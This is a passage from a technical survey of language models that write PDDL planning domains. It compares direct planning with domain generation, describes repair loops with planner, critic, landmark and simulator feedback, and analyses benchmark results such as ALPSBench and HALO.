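LAMA began to fail or return increasingly long plans at about 25 target blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100. However, the classical planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. Gemini failed unpredictably as the problems grew and solved about 58% overall. The paper is inconsistent about plan quality. It describes the successful plans as staying at the shortest length, but elsewhere reports a shortest plan for 21% of these problems. When two targets shared a tower, that share fell to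 10%, and the valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than the shortest possible.

Direct planning depends heavily on the model and on how regular the problem is, which may explain why these results differ from the collapse at 30 blocks that Jiang and colleagues found. They tested the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on random arrangements of blocks that don't follow the simple pattern above.

Newer models are also much less reliable on unfamiliar puzzles. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning about topological relations, such as whether one thing encloses another. GPT-6 Astra had the best planning score, 49.8%. It solved 82% of the easy planning problems, while people solved 99.9%. The test doesn't use PDDL, so we can't tell from it whether writing a PDDL model would have helped.

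### The same model with and without a domain

Corrêa et al. and Bohnet et al. gave the language model a correct domain file. Their results weaken the argument that planners search better than language models, but they don't show whether a model given only an English description should plan directly or write a domain file first.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, compared the two approaches more directly. A model either wrote a plan from the text or, as part of an agent system, wrote and revised PDDL files for a planner. The table shows the percentage of PlanBench tasks solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems:

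| Task | GPT-5.4, directly | GPT-5.4, with PDDL | Gemini 3 Flash, directly | Gemini 3 Flash, with PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocks with misleading names | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

Writing PDDL greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's. However, GPT-5.4 scored suspiciously low when planning directly. It averaged 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same four tasks. Something in the set-up, perhaps how much the model reasoned before answering, may have lowered GPT-5.4's direct score, in which case the gain from PDDL is overstated.

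On hard versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, writing PDDL raised GPT-5-mini's score from about 13% to 34% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. On scheduling tasks such as finding a meeting time, writing PDDL barely changed the stronger models' scores.

The scoring also makes the results less certain. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan, translated into English, matched a reference answer. When it judged the same results three times, the success rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. A plan validator would have returned the same result each time and accepted any correct plan, whether or not it matched the reference.

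*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* also reports that, in three domains, a trained model using a planner beat commercial models planning directly. It warns that the comparison is not equal, since only the trained model had a planner.

Among these tests, only NL-pddlgym gives both approaches text without preconditions or effects and then runs the plans in an environment. The strongest model it tested was DeepSeek v4 Flash. A model that plans as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro might close the 16-problem gap, but it might also write better domains, in which case the gap might remain.

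## Feedback, repair and agents

PDDLCoder solved about twice as many NL-pddlgym problems as NL2Plan, even though both used DeepSeek v4 Flash to write their files. Much of the difference comes from the repair loop, in which a program or a second model reports faults and the writing model revises its files. A loop can fix only the errors that its feedback reveals, and these differ greatly between kinds of feedback.

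### Which errors each kind of feedback reveals

The table applies eight kinds of feedback to the three faulty copies of the ball domain, using the two-ball problem.

| Feedback | What it requires besides the files | Copy 2 ("pick" needs no free hand) | Copy 3 ("move" needs a free hand) | Copy 4 (old location stays true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser messages | nothing | missed | missed | missed |
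| "No plan found" | a problem that should have a solution | missed | found | missed |
| A known good plan | the seven-action plan | missed | found | missed |
| Landmarks | a list of actions that every plan must include | found | no plan to check | missed |
| Known bad plans | the five-action and nine-action plans, and the step at which each must fail | found | found | found |
| An environment that runs the plan | a simulator or a robot | found | no plan to run | missed |
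| A language model that reads the plan | the English description | probably found | no plan to read | missed |
| A person who reads the domain | knowledge of the task | found, with care | found, with care | found, with care |

A failed search and a check of a known good plan both show that Copy 3 is faulty, but the check gives more detail. VAL would report that "move left right" fails at step 2 because "free" is false.

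Landmarks are used in the other direction, to test the plans that the generated domain allows. All six different actions in the seven-action plan are landmarks. "Move right left" is one of them because a one-handed robot has to go back for the second ball. The five-action plan from Copy 2 leaves that action out. Copy 4's plans contain all six landmarks.

Testing with bad plans finds the most errors of any automatic check here. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher define a bad plan as one that must fail at a specified step, with every earlier step working. The five-action plan must fail at step 2, when the robot reaches for a second ball, but Copy 2 allows that step. The nine-action plan, in which the robot goes back for a ball it has already moved, must fail at step 5, but in Copy 4 it runs to the end. In Copy 3, the same plan fails too early, at step 2.

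An environment that only runs the finished plan does not reveal the fault in Copy 4, because the plan works. If the environment also reported its full state after every action, the fault would appear at step 1, when the robot has lifted ball 1 but Copy 4 still lists the ball as being in the left room.

### When the planner finds no plan

After a failed search, the obvious fix is to loosen the domain by removing a precondition or adding an effect. If a repair makes the problem solvable without changing the problem file, the repaired domain must let some action sequence succeed that used to fail. It does not follow that this feedback can only push a model towards domains that allow too much.

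However, that sequence may be one that should have succeeded. In Copy 3, removing (free) from the precondition of "move" restores the original domain. Removing (not (free)) from the effects of "pick" also lets the planner find a plan, but the wrong one, because the hand never counts as full and the robot can carry both balls at once. The planner's message doesn't show which edit is correct, and the loop ends after either one.

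A repair can also add to the domain instead of removing conditions from it. In the version that uses "busy", if "drop" does not delete "busy", the robot can never pick up a second ball. The fix is to add the missing deletion.

The model can sometimes repair a domain without changing its existing actions. In one case from *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), the domain had no action for starting a microwave, and the language model added one. The system also lets the model confirm the planner's result that a task has no solution, and then returns no plan.

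The model can also change the problem file. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 21 repair agents, one of which looks for missing initial facts that keep the planner from finding a solution. This agent's prompt allows it to add only facts that must be true according to the description, but a validator cannot enforce this. If the agent added the fact that ball 2 is already on the right, the planner would find a three-action plan and VAL would accept it. Musumeci and colleagues tell the model in their prompts not to change the initial state, so that it can't remove an error by inventing an easier starting point.

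Sometimes the planner runs out of time. Mangannavar and colleagues note that a timeout does not show whether a plan exists. It may then be best to make the problem smaller, and another of their agents does this by removing redundant objects and facts.

A failed search therefore doesn't force a model to loosen its domain too far. The bias arises because the loop stops at the first plan, and a domain that allows too much usually has one, so the model gets no signal that its domain is too loose. Testing goals that should be impossible could provide that signal. Copy 2 has a plan for holding both balls and Copy 4 has one for putting ball 1 in both rooms, and each plan proves that its domain is wrong.

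### How PDDLCoder repairs its files

*PDDLCoder* gives a language model a set of tools and lets it decide which to use next, for up to 50 steps. It can use:

- file tools that create, read and edit the domain and problem files. Before saving an edit, the edit tool runs VAL's parser and rejects the edit if it finds a syntax error.
- syntax checks by VAL, which reports line numbers, and by the part of Fast Downward that reads the files, which is stricter.
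- Fast Downward itself, with a limit of one minute and 4 gigabytes of memory. If no plan exists, the tool reports how many facts and actions are reachable, which actions can never become possible, and whether the goal can be satisfied.
- a critic, which is a second language model that reviews the plan.

The critic receives the English texts, the list of actions and the plan, but not the PDDL. *PDDLCoder* withholds the files so that the critic judges whether the actions make sense in the real task, not how the model wrote them down. In Copy 2, for instance, the critic would see a robot pick up two balls in a row, but not the file that allows it. But the critic can't detect a fault that the plan doesn't use, so it would miss the one in Copy 4.

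The researchers removed parts of the system and ran each version once on the 106 problems:

| Version | Plan found | Plan found but wrong | Solved | Output tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 104 | 9 | 95 | 33,000 |
| Critic sees the plan in the model's own notation | 98 | 11 | 87 | 41,000 |
| No critic | 101 | 28 | 73 | 15,000 |
| File tools only | 87 | 19 | 68 | 18,000 |
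| Same tools in a fixed order | 85 | 25 | 60 | 57,000 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows shows that the syntax checks and the planner raised the number of problems with a plan by 14, but the number solved rose by only five, and the number with a wrong plan rose by nine. This is what one would expect from feedback that stops as soon as the planner finds any plan.

The critic then raised the number of solved problems from 73 to 95 while barely changing the number that had a plan. Sixteen of the additional problems were about rings on pegs, and eight were about satellites. The version without the critic solved two more Tower of Hanoi problems. The critic more than doubled the number of output tokens.

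Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, when the critic saw the plan in the model's own notation instead of the environment's shorter one, seven files were syntactically invalid, compared with none in the complete system. A plan's notation should have little effect on syntax. The critic's gain of 22 problems is much larger than this difference.

The fixed order did worst, even though it used the same tools. The model had to write the domain, then the problem, then a plan, with up to five rounds of correction at each stage. It also produced more output, because it rewrote the whole file for each change instead of editing a few lines. The number of attempts differed between the two versions, so the comparison is only rough evidence for letting the model choose the order.

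The critic's feedback makes a domain more restrictive, the opposite of the planner's effect, and it can go too far. In the published run about rings, the critic's objection turned an over-permissive domain into an over-restrictive one. The critic then approved the new domain because it received only a plan that worked.

The critic is also limited by the language model behind it. With Gemma 4 31B, 31 of the 96 plans were wrong, and the critic often failed to point out the faults. Weaker models such as GLM 4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout had trouble earlier in the process, often repeating the same invalid edit until they ran out of steps. The loop that Rosa and colleagues built for problem files avoids this by stopping when a new version is identical to the last one. It also asks the model for the smallest set of edits that fixes the reported faults and repeats the task description each time.

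### Planner feedback with a debate

The agent system that Liu, Kong and colleagues built, LLM-DMGR, adds information before drafting, during drafting and after it.

Before the language model writes a draft, a program breaks the English description into triples such as (robot, at, room). It looks up the words in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and VerbNet, which lists the roles that go with each verb. The triples and definitions become part of the prompt.

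The model gets up to three rounds of corrections while writing each action. A rule-based program checks types and the use of predicates. A language model then looks for inconsistencies between actions, such as using both "tile-clear" and "tile-free" for the same property. These checks mostly concern naming and form, and none of the examples shows them catching a missing precondition or effect.

Once the domain is complete, the model writes a problem file for one task, and several planners try to solve it. If any planner finds a plan, the process stops. Otherwise, two agents each analyse the output of one planner and suggest changes. They debate the suggestions, a third agent combines the best ones, and the model rewrites all the actions using this advice. This happens at most three times. If the goal is unreachable, the advice is to add missing predicates or effects, which loosens the domain.

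The finished domain then faces ten new problems. The table shows the average share for which a planner found a plan, over ten domains and three runs:

| Method | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| One draft, then rewrites based on planner feedback | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| One draft after step-by-step reasoning | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| LLM-DMGR without the word knowledge | 0.85 | 0.86 |
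| LLM-DMGR without the checks on each action | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| LLM-DMGR without planner feedback | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LLM-DMGR | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Planner feedback by itself helped less than asking the model to reason before writing. In the complete system, removing the planner stage and its debate lowered performance by five points with DeepSeek and three with GPT-5-mini. Because both were removed together, the experiment does not show whether the debate helps.

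Nearly all of the improvement over a single reasoned draft comes from two domains, Termes and Barman. In Barman, LLM-DMGR scored 0.47 with DeepSeek and 0.33 with GPT-5-mini, while the other methods solved nothing. Because all ten problems in a run share one domain file, three runs test only three files per domain, and one working file out of three would give a score of 0.33.

The bigger limitation is that these scores count any plan found in the generated domain, even if it doesn't solve the original problem. PDDLCoder without its critic found plans for 101 of 106 problems, so it would also score 0.95 by this measure, but it solved only 69% of the problems. LLM-DMGR's true success rate could be anywhere up to 0.95. The high semantic coverage of its domains is some evidence that they are better than this comparison suggests.

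### Good and bad plans as tests

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher treat repair as an exact problem. An edit adds or removes one condition in an action's preconditions or effects. A set of edits solves the problem if every good plan then reaches its goal and every bad plan first fails at the step where it should.

The symbolic program used for comparison lists, for each failed test, the edits that could fix it. It applies the smallest set of edits that deals with every failure, then reruns the tests in case the edits broke something else. If two sets are equally small, it picks one arbitrarily.

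Copy 3 shows why bad plans matter when choosing between repairs. If the seven-action plan is the only test, removing (free) from "move" and removing (not (free)) from "pick" are equally good repairs, since each takes one edit. Adding the five-action plan as a bad plan rules out the second repair, which would let the robot pick up both balls.

Language models can use the names of actions and predicates to choose between such repairs. In the tests on twelve damaged domains, models saw the domain either alone or with the good and bad plans. DeepSeek V4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting passed 92% of the tests with the plans, up from 65% without them. This was the best result of any model, but DeepSeek still missed some faults that it could have found by following the plans in its prompt. GLM 5.2 improved from 82% to 85% with the plans, but its edits matched the true corrections less closely.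 Some smaller models did worse with the plans, including gpt-oss-120b at high effort, which fell from 40% to 9%. Each result comes from a single run per domain.

A symbolic program can run the tests after every edit, so a system does not have to rely on the language model's output to know whether they pass. Oswald and colleagues built a loop that works this way in 2026, using good plans and landmarks.

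### Plans and landmarks from a reference domain

Oswald and colleagues used eight domains, some standard, such as block stacking, and some new or obscure. The language model first wrote one action at a time from an English description, and a parser checked the syntax. The feedback came from five problems separate from the five used for scoring.

For plan feedback, VAL checked up to two good plans per problem in the generated domain. If a plan failed, the message gave the action that was not possible or included a note that the plan missed the goal. For landmark feedback, a planner produced plans in the generated domain, and the message included any missing landmarks. A landmark could also be a set of actions of which every plan must contain at least one, such as a two-handed robot picking up the ball with its left or right hand.

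In the simpler version, the model received one randomly chosen message at a time and rewrote the domain, up to 15 times. In the version with search, the model wrote a new domain for each of several messages, and the program continued from the most promising one. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini, with 20 runs for each of the eight domains. The score is the average heuristic domain equivalence (HDE), and a perfect run scores 100%.

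| Feedback | Average HDE | Perfect runs out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17 |
| Plans, random message | 64% | 31 |
| Plans, search | 68% | 28 |
| Landmarks, random message | 71% | 35 |
| Landmarks, search | 72% | 27 |
| Both, random message | 67% | 32 |
| Both, search | 71% | 34 |

Every kind of feedback improved the average. With both kinds and search, GPT-5-mini wrote a perfect version of each of the eight domains at least once, but for a domain based on Pac-Man it did so in only one of 20 runs. Overall, 34 of the 160 runs produced a perfect domain.

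Feedback also lowered results on some domains. On block stacking, the average was 80% without feedback and 72% with both kinds of feedback and search. On a hiking domain, plan feedback with random messages raised the average from 75% to 90%, while the same feedback with search lowered it to 67%. Some of these changes may be chance, since the standard errors for single domains are mostly between three and nine points. Gains also depended on the model. With both kinds of feedback and search, GPT-5-nano rose from 46% to 66%, but DeepSeek's chat model rose only from 44% to 48%, which is within the margin of error.

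Search led to fewer perfect runs than random messages did, both for plans and for landmarks. The scoring may be part of the reason. The program scores a candidate by how many good plans fail in it, adjusted for how many revisions led to it, and stops when no good plan fails. All good plans work in Copy 2, so the search would stop there even if the landmark feedback showed a fault. With random landmark messages, the loop continues until no landmark is missing.

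Landmarks did at least as well as complete plans, and Oswald and colleagues point out that this could make the method easier for people without planning expertise. In the experiment, a program calculated the landmarks from the reference domain, which a user with a new task does not have. But a user who has never seen PDDL could still supply some landmarks from knowledge of the task, for example that the robot has to go back for the second ball.

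### Choosing a run without a reference

A run is judged perfect by comparison with a reference domain. A user who already had a reference domain would not need to generate one, and a user without one could not score the 20 generated files this way. Picking one of GPT-5-mini's 160 domains at random would give a perfect one 21% of the time.

The user could write a few good plans by hand and discard every domain in which one fails. A perfect domain should pass this test, but Copies 2 and 4 also pass, so the remaining files would mostly contain over-permissive errors.

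Another option is to compare the runs with each other. The HDE test can compare any two domains that use the same names, even if neither is a reference, and these runs share the action names and the predicates in the problem files. Perfect domains should accept nearly all of each other's plans, while domains with different mistakes should disagree. In a domain based on the puzzle game Bloxorz, seven of the 20 runs were perfect, which could be enough to form a recognizable group. In the Pac-Man domain, the only perfect run would have no other perfect run to match. Runs that share an omission would also agree, so the largest group could be wrong.

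Disagreements between runs may be more useful than agreement because they can become questions for the user. If one domain allows a plan and another forbids it, the first step they disagree on gives a concrete situation to ask about. For the original ball domain and Copy 2, the question would be whether the robot can pick up ball 2 while holding ball 1. A user can answer this without reading any PDDL, and either answer rules out at least one of the two files. Coulter and colleagues' method of searching for a mismatch could find such situations automatically, as long as the action parameters also match. Comparing runs would still miss an omission that they all share.

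### Feedback from a simulator

Musumeci and colleagues test the finished plan in a simulator of the true domain and use the result to correct the files. They ran their system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20 problems from each of seven domains. On average, 73% of the plans ran in the simulator. The share was 90% for block stacking, Barman and Grippers, 45% for changing tyres and 35% for a domain about storage. VAL accepted every storage plan when checking it against the generated domain, although about two thirds of those plans failed in the simulator.

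They also report that no plan from any other method ran in the simulator, and conclude that feedback from a simulator is essential. A fault in how the test translated or ran these plans is a more likely explanation than that none of them worked. The other methods include LLM+P, which receives the correct domain, and direct planning by models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved most of the hard problems in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. The differences between domains are better evidence, because the plans being compared all went through the same process.

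### Tests that the system writes itself

Most users don't have a simulator, so *Agent2World* instead uses tests that language models write from the description. It searches the web for missing background and drafts a world model, which two agents then test. One writes small programs that each check one predicate, action or invariant. The other tries to carry out tasks in the world model and records what goes wrong, such as a goal it can't reach.

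This is the only automatic feedback discussed here that could find all three faulty copies without a reference, a simulator or known plans. One test could check that a robot with a full hand can't pick up a ball, and another that a ball is no longer in the room after the robot lifts it. But language models write both the domain and the tests, so they may overlook the same limit in both. The web search can help if someone has described the task online, which is less likely for a new task.

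Revision after testing changed few of the PDDL domains in *Text2World*. On two benchmarks in which the world model is a Python program, revision improved 69% and 93% of the programs and made none worse. The test-writing agent made the biggest difference in one of these benchmarks, a set of simulated physics environments. Removing it lowered the accuracy of next-state predictions in the simpler environments by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. This ablation did not cover PDDL, so it is unclear how much the tests help with planning domains.

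A single agent with the same tools produced valid files 79% of the time on *Text2World*, compared with 93% for the team. The average precondition score was 60.1 for the single agent and 63.7 for the team. Dividing these scores by the share of valid files gives 76 for the single agent and 68 for the team. The additional agents therefore increased the number of valid files but did not make the average valid file more accurate.

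In the error analysis, early drafts mostly had wrong formats or argument counts, and revision removed these errors. The remaining errors were mostly about what actions do.

### Training on successful repairs

A repair loop also produces training data, because it records each fault together with the change that fixed it. *Agent2World* uses such records for training, keeping only those whose final world model worked and passed the system's own tests. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B produced more valid PDDL files, but among the valid files the precondition score fell from 59 to 39 and the effect score from 64 to 48. The scores may have fallen because the additional valid files come from harder domains, but they are not evidence that the model learned to describe actions better.

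Mangannavar and colleagues instead trained the orchestrator, the part of the system that selects which repair agent to call after each failed attempt. Their method, HALO, published in June 2026, builds on the agents of La Malfa and colleagues, but replaces the large language model that served as orchestrator with a small model that runs on one graphics card.

Of the 21 agents, 13 come from the earlier system, including some that fix syntax errors, remove invented predicates or check whether the files contain all the constraints. Five are ordinary programs that repair a plan, for example by reordering its actions. The other three are language model agents that correct the type hierarchy, widen the types that a predicate accepts or add missing initial facts. The plan-repair programs act when a planner returns a plan that fails validation. This should be rare, because a sound planner's plans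 are valid in the domain it was given.

To train the small model, the researchers had GPT-5-mini act as the orchestrator and kept the roughly 200 runs that ended with a plan the validator accepted. They expanded these to about 5,000 by rewording the descriptions and renaming objects, then used a language model to filter out runs with incoherent steps, which left about 2,000. From these, the small model learned to output a single token, the number of the next agent to call. Fixed rules make about a third of all decisions. They cover three simple situations, such as a syntax error, after which they call the syntax agent.

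HALO solved 94.9% of the PlanBench problems, compared with 91.6% when the orchestrator was GPT-5-mini and 97.8% when it was Gemini 3 Flash, both larger models. On scheduling tasks such as arranging meetings, HALO solved 88.8%, GPT-5-mini 51.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 91.7%. The orchestrator cost about 18 cents per problem with GPT-5-mini and 0.4 cents with HALO. These figures exclude the repair agents' own calls to a language model, so the saving on the whole system is smaller. When the researchers left four domains out of the training, the success rate on them was at most about eight percentage points lower.

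A run counts as a success here if the validator accepts the plan using the files the system itself generated. If the generated files for a meeting leave out one person's appointment, the plan can double-book that person and still count as a success. The training data has the same weakness, because the orchestrator learns equally from any run that ends with an accepted plan, whether the run repaired Copy 3 by removing (free) from "move" or by letting "pick" leave the hand free.

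## Why valid domains misdescribe the task

Repair loops remove the errors that stop a planner but leave many others. To count and classify the remaining errors, researchers need domains that were not in any model's training data, because a model can reproduce a memorized domain correctly without working it out. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 such domains by hand for *ALPSBench* (2026).

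### Twenty-four new domains

The benchmark has three tiers of eight domains each. In the easy tier, actions follow one another in a simple order. The medium tier adds resources that run out, routes across a grid and deeper type hierarchies. The hard tier needs more than basic STRIPS actions, including conditional effects, which occur only if some condition holds, and statements about all objects of a type. In one medium domain, firefighters rescue people from a burning building, and a firefighter who enters a hallway with debris in it cannot leave until somebody picks up the debris.

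Every prompt contained a general description of the domain and explained its types and predicates. The actions came with three levels of detail. For "pick" in the ball domain, they would look like this:

- **Skeleton:** pick (?b - ball ?r - room)
- **Base:** the same, plus "the robot picks up ball b in room r"
- **Flipped:** the same as the base, plus "if ball b is in room r and the hand is free"

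The flipped version adds exactly the preconditions that the action reverses. It omits the requirement that the robot be in the room, because picking up a ball doesn't move the robot.

Nine models from 2023 to 2025 wrote the actions separately, all at once, or one at a time with the option of revising earlier ones. They could correct syntax errors up to three times. With base descriptions, an average of 89% to 96% of the easy and medium domains were valid, depending on the drafting method, compared with 67% to 72% of the hard ones. GPT-5-mini wrote a valid file for every easy, medium and hard domain when it could revise earlier actions.

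Far fewer domains behaved like the originals. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues ran the all-or-nothing version of heuristic domain equivalence on the 16 easy and medium domains. GPT-5-mini with skeleton descriptions did best, with 5 of the 16 passing. The number of faithful domains may be somewhat higher, because a harmless choice such as forbidding moves from a room to itself would make a whole domain fail.

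The table gives F1 scores for GPT-5-mini's preconditions and effects, measured against the reference. All the files in it were valid, so the averages include no zeros for invalid files.

| Description | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | 65.5 | 71.5 |
| Base | 66.0 | 71.8 |
| Flipped | 80.6 | 95.9 |

The one-line summary in the base version made almost no difference, probably because it repeats what a name like "pickup-debris" already conveys. The flipped scores seem to cover only 16 domains, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Within each row, however, preconditions score lower than effects, and the gap is widest for the flipped descriptions. A phrase such as "if the hand is free" gives the model a precondition and hints at an effect, that the hand is no longer free afterwards. Preconditions that stay true throughout the action remain unstated, and the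 models often left them out.

### How the hard domains fail

The planner that lists many plans cannot read conditional effects, so Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues used a simpler test for the hard tier. For four problems per domain, Fast Downward looked for one plan in the reference domain and one in the generated domain, and they tried each plan in the other domain. They sorted the outcomes as follows:

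- **No plan:** the planner finds nothing in the generated domain, as with Copy 3.
- **Incompatible:** neither plan works in the other domain.
- **Over-restrictive:** only the generated domain's plan works in the other domain.
- **Over-permissive:** only the reference plan works in the other domain, as with Copy 2.
- **Aligned:** both plans work.

The table gives the results for skeleton descriptions, with 32 cases per model.

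| Model | No plan | Incompatible | Over-restrictive | Over-permissive | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 12 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| o3-mini | 8 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
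| All | 108 | 61 | 3 | 58 | 58 |

The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had 11 aligned cases (34.4%). Even this measure is generous, because Copy 4 would also count as aligned on the two-ball problem if the planner returned one of its shortest plans.

Across all nine models, the most common discrepancy was that the planner found no plan. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues instead call over-permissive domains the most common, which is true of o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b. The imbalance toward over-permissive domains is clear only in the 61 cases where exactly one of the two plans failed, 58 of which were over-permissive.

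They attribute this to missing preconditions, which fits the low precondition scores. The test also contributes to the imbalance. An unnecessary precondition often blocks every route to the goal, as in Copy 3, and the case then counts as "no plan". It counts as over-restrictive only if another route remains open, so some of the 108 cases without a plan are probably over-restrictive domains. A missing precondition, by contrast, opens shortcuts that a planner tends to take, so the mistake is visible in the plan.

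When the search fails, the user at least knows something may be wrong. In the other 180 cases the user would have received a plan, and 119 of those plans, about two thirds, would have failed in the reference domain.

### Looking for planted faults

The second half of the benchmark tests whether models can find such mistakes in an existing file. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues altered single actions in the eight medium domains and left the others correct. They added a condition that did not belong, removed one that did, or added an effect that wrongly reversed a precondition. The models received the domain and its description and answered 120 questions, each asked in yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open form, with the open form asking for the predicate at fault. Forty of the 120 did not specify the kind of fault to look for.

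The table shows average accuracy over the nine models, without worked examples.

| Fault in question | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added condition | 83.0% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
| Missing condition | 70.5% | 75.3% | 44.5% |
| Reversed condition | 85.4% | 68.1% | 53.7% |
| Not named | 76.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |

Missing conditions were the hardest to spot in the yes/no and open formats. A reader can check whether an added condition belongs, but has to think of a missing condition before checking it. Multiple choice removes this difficulty by listing candidates, which may be why missing conditions were the easiest to spot in that format. On the open questions, putting two worked examples in the prompt nearly closed the gap between them, with models scoring 54.2% for missing conditions and 54.8% for added ones.

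When the question did not name the fault, accuracy was about nine points lower in multiple choice and two points lower in the yes/no format than the average for named faults. With worked examples, the yes/no gap grew to 11 points. On open questions, the models did better when the fault was not named, so the drop depends on the question format.

In the yes/no format, the models also flagged 189 of 648 correct actions (29%) as faulty and missed 50 of 432 faulty ones (12%). If a model with these error rates reviews a domain with ten actions, one of them faulty, it will probably find the fault but also flag two or three correct actions, so roughly three out of four warnings will be false. If the writing model acts on all of them, the review can do more harm than good. This fits the earlier experiment in which reviewing models suggested removing predicates that an action needed.

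Current models are better at this kind of task. In the repair tests by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, when the models saw only the damaged domain, the best 2025 model, gpt-oss-120b, had an F1 score of 0.53, and the best 2026 model had 0.85. Because gpt-oss-120b also had the most aligned cases in the hard tier of *ALPSBench*, that benchmark's results probably understate what the newest models can do. Part of the improvement may come from memorization, though, because the damaged domains are public.

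### What people leave out of descriptions

One explanation for unfaithful domains is that people describe what an action does and leave its conditions to common sense. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, by Huang and Zhang, tests how much the wording matters. The models wrote both PDDL files from descriptions at three levels of naturalness. For picking up a block, these were:

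- **Heavily templated:** a list of the facts that must be true beforehand and of those that become true or false, almost a word-for-word translation of the PDDL.
- **Moderately templated:** ordinary sentences that still give each condition, for example that the hand must be empty and that no other block may be on top.
- **Natural:** a short account of the game, such as that a robot arm moves one block at a time and can only take the top one.

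GPT-4o drafted the natural descriptions, and people checked them. The table shows how many of 100 problems had a plan, and how many of those plans worked in the reference domain.

| Task and model | Heavily templated | Moderately templated | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, GPT-4o | 89 found, 89 correct | 77 found, 67 correct | 64 found, 60 correct |
| Blocks, DeepSeek-R1 | 84 found, 84 correct | 76 found, 75 correct | 83 found, 81 correct |
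| Logistics, o3-mini | 55 found, 47 correct | 51 found, 39 correct | 43 found, 7 correct |
| Logistics, DeepSeek-R1 | 64 found, 64 correct | 73 found, 73 correct | 51 found, 9 correct |

In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, o3-mini found plans for 55 problems with heavily templated text and 43 with natural text, but its correct plans fell from 47 to 7. For DeepSeek-R1, correct plans fell from all 64 of those found to 9 of 51. With the same planner, each model's files led to mostly correct plans or mostly wrong ones, depending on how the text described the task. An evaluation that uses templated text and counts solvable problems would miss this.

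People leave out whatever a listener would infer, which includes effects as well as preconditions. Huang and Zhang examined samples of 20 failures from natural descriptions. For GPT-4o on Logistics, 17 had wrong preconditions and 9 had wrong effects. For GPT-4o-mini on blocks, 11 had wrong preconditions and 18 had wrong effects. A typical wrong effect was that lifting a block did not make the one below it available. In each sample, 19 of the 20 domains also lacked a needed predicate. The *ALPSBench* prompts supply the predicates, so models could not make that mistake there.

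Of GPT-4o's 20 failures with blocks, 18 had errors in the problem file and only two in the domain file. A natural description leaves out that the top block of a stack is "clear", because readers can infer it. If the model also leaves this fact out of the initial state, the robot cannot pick up the block, even if the domain is correct. Rosa and colleagues also found that small omissions in the initial state were a common cause of failure when models wrote only problem files. The domain cannot catch these mistakes. The standard Blocksworld domain, for instance, allows a problem file to start with blocks stacked in a circle.

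Complete descriptions reduce the errors but do not eliminate them, as GPT-4o's results on *Text2World* showed.

### The ring-and-peg task

In the ring-and-peg problems used to test *PDDLCoder*, DeepSeek v4 Flash often omitted the rule that only the top ring can be moved from its domains, although it almost always followed the rule when planning directly. According to the task description, a robot arm sorts colored rings onto pegs of the same colors, rings can only go on pegs, and the robot must move to a peg before picking up a ring there. "Pick" is defined as closing the gripper at the current position. The description does not cover what happens when two rings share a peg.

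DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 12 of the 30 problems when it wrote PDDL with the agent's tools but without the critic that reads the plan, and 28 with the critic. Gemma 4 31B solved 21 problems by planning directly, but only 3 and 2 with the two earlier methods of writing domains. The omission therefore does not come from a gap in the models' knowledge.

Ambiguity does not explain the omission either. The sentence that rings can only go on pegs could mean that a ring may not go on top of another ring, so the agent's later domain, though too restrictive in allowing only one ring per peg, is a defensible reading. No reading supports the agent's first domain, which let the robot pull out a ring from underneath another one.

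A more likely reason is that a model writing a plan only has to avoid impossible steps in one sequence, and can track the pegs as it goes, while a model writing a domain has to rule out every impossible step in advance, including ones that nothing prompts it to consider. The planner then searches all the sequences that the domain allows. In the published run, the yellow ring must go to a peg that already holds the green one, and the green ring must go to a peg that holds the pink one. With the rule about the top ring, the robot has to move pink first, then green, then yellow, and the shortest plan has 12 actions. Without the rule, the planner finds a shorter but impossible plan of 10 actions, in which the robot puts the yellow ring down, takes the green one from underneath it, and so on.

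This also explains why the critic helps so much here. It reads a concrete plan in which the robot reaches for a ring with another ring on top, so it does not have to identify the missing condition without an example.

### Falling back on a familiar domain

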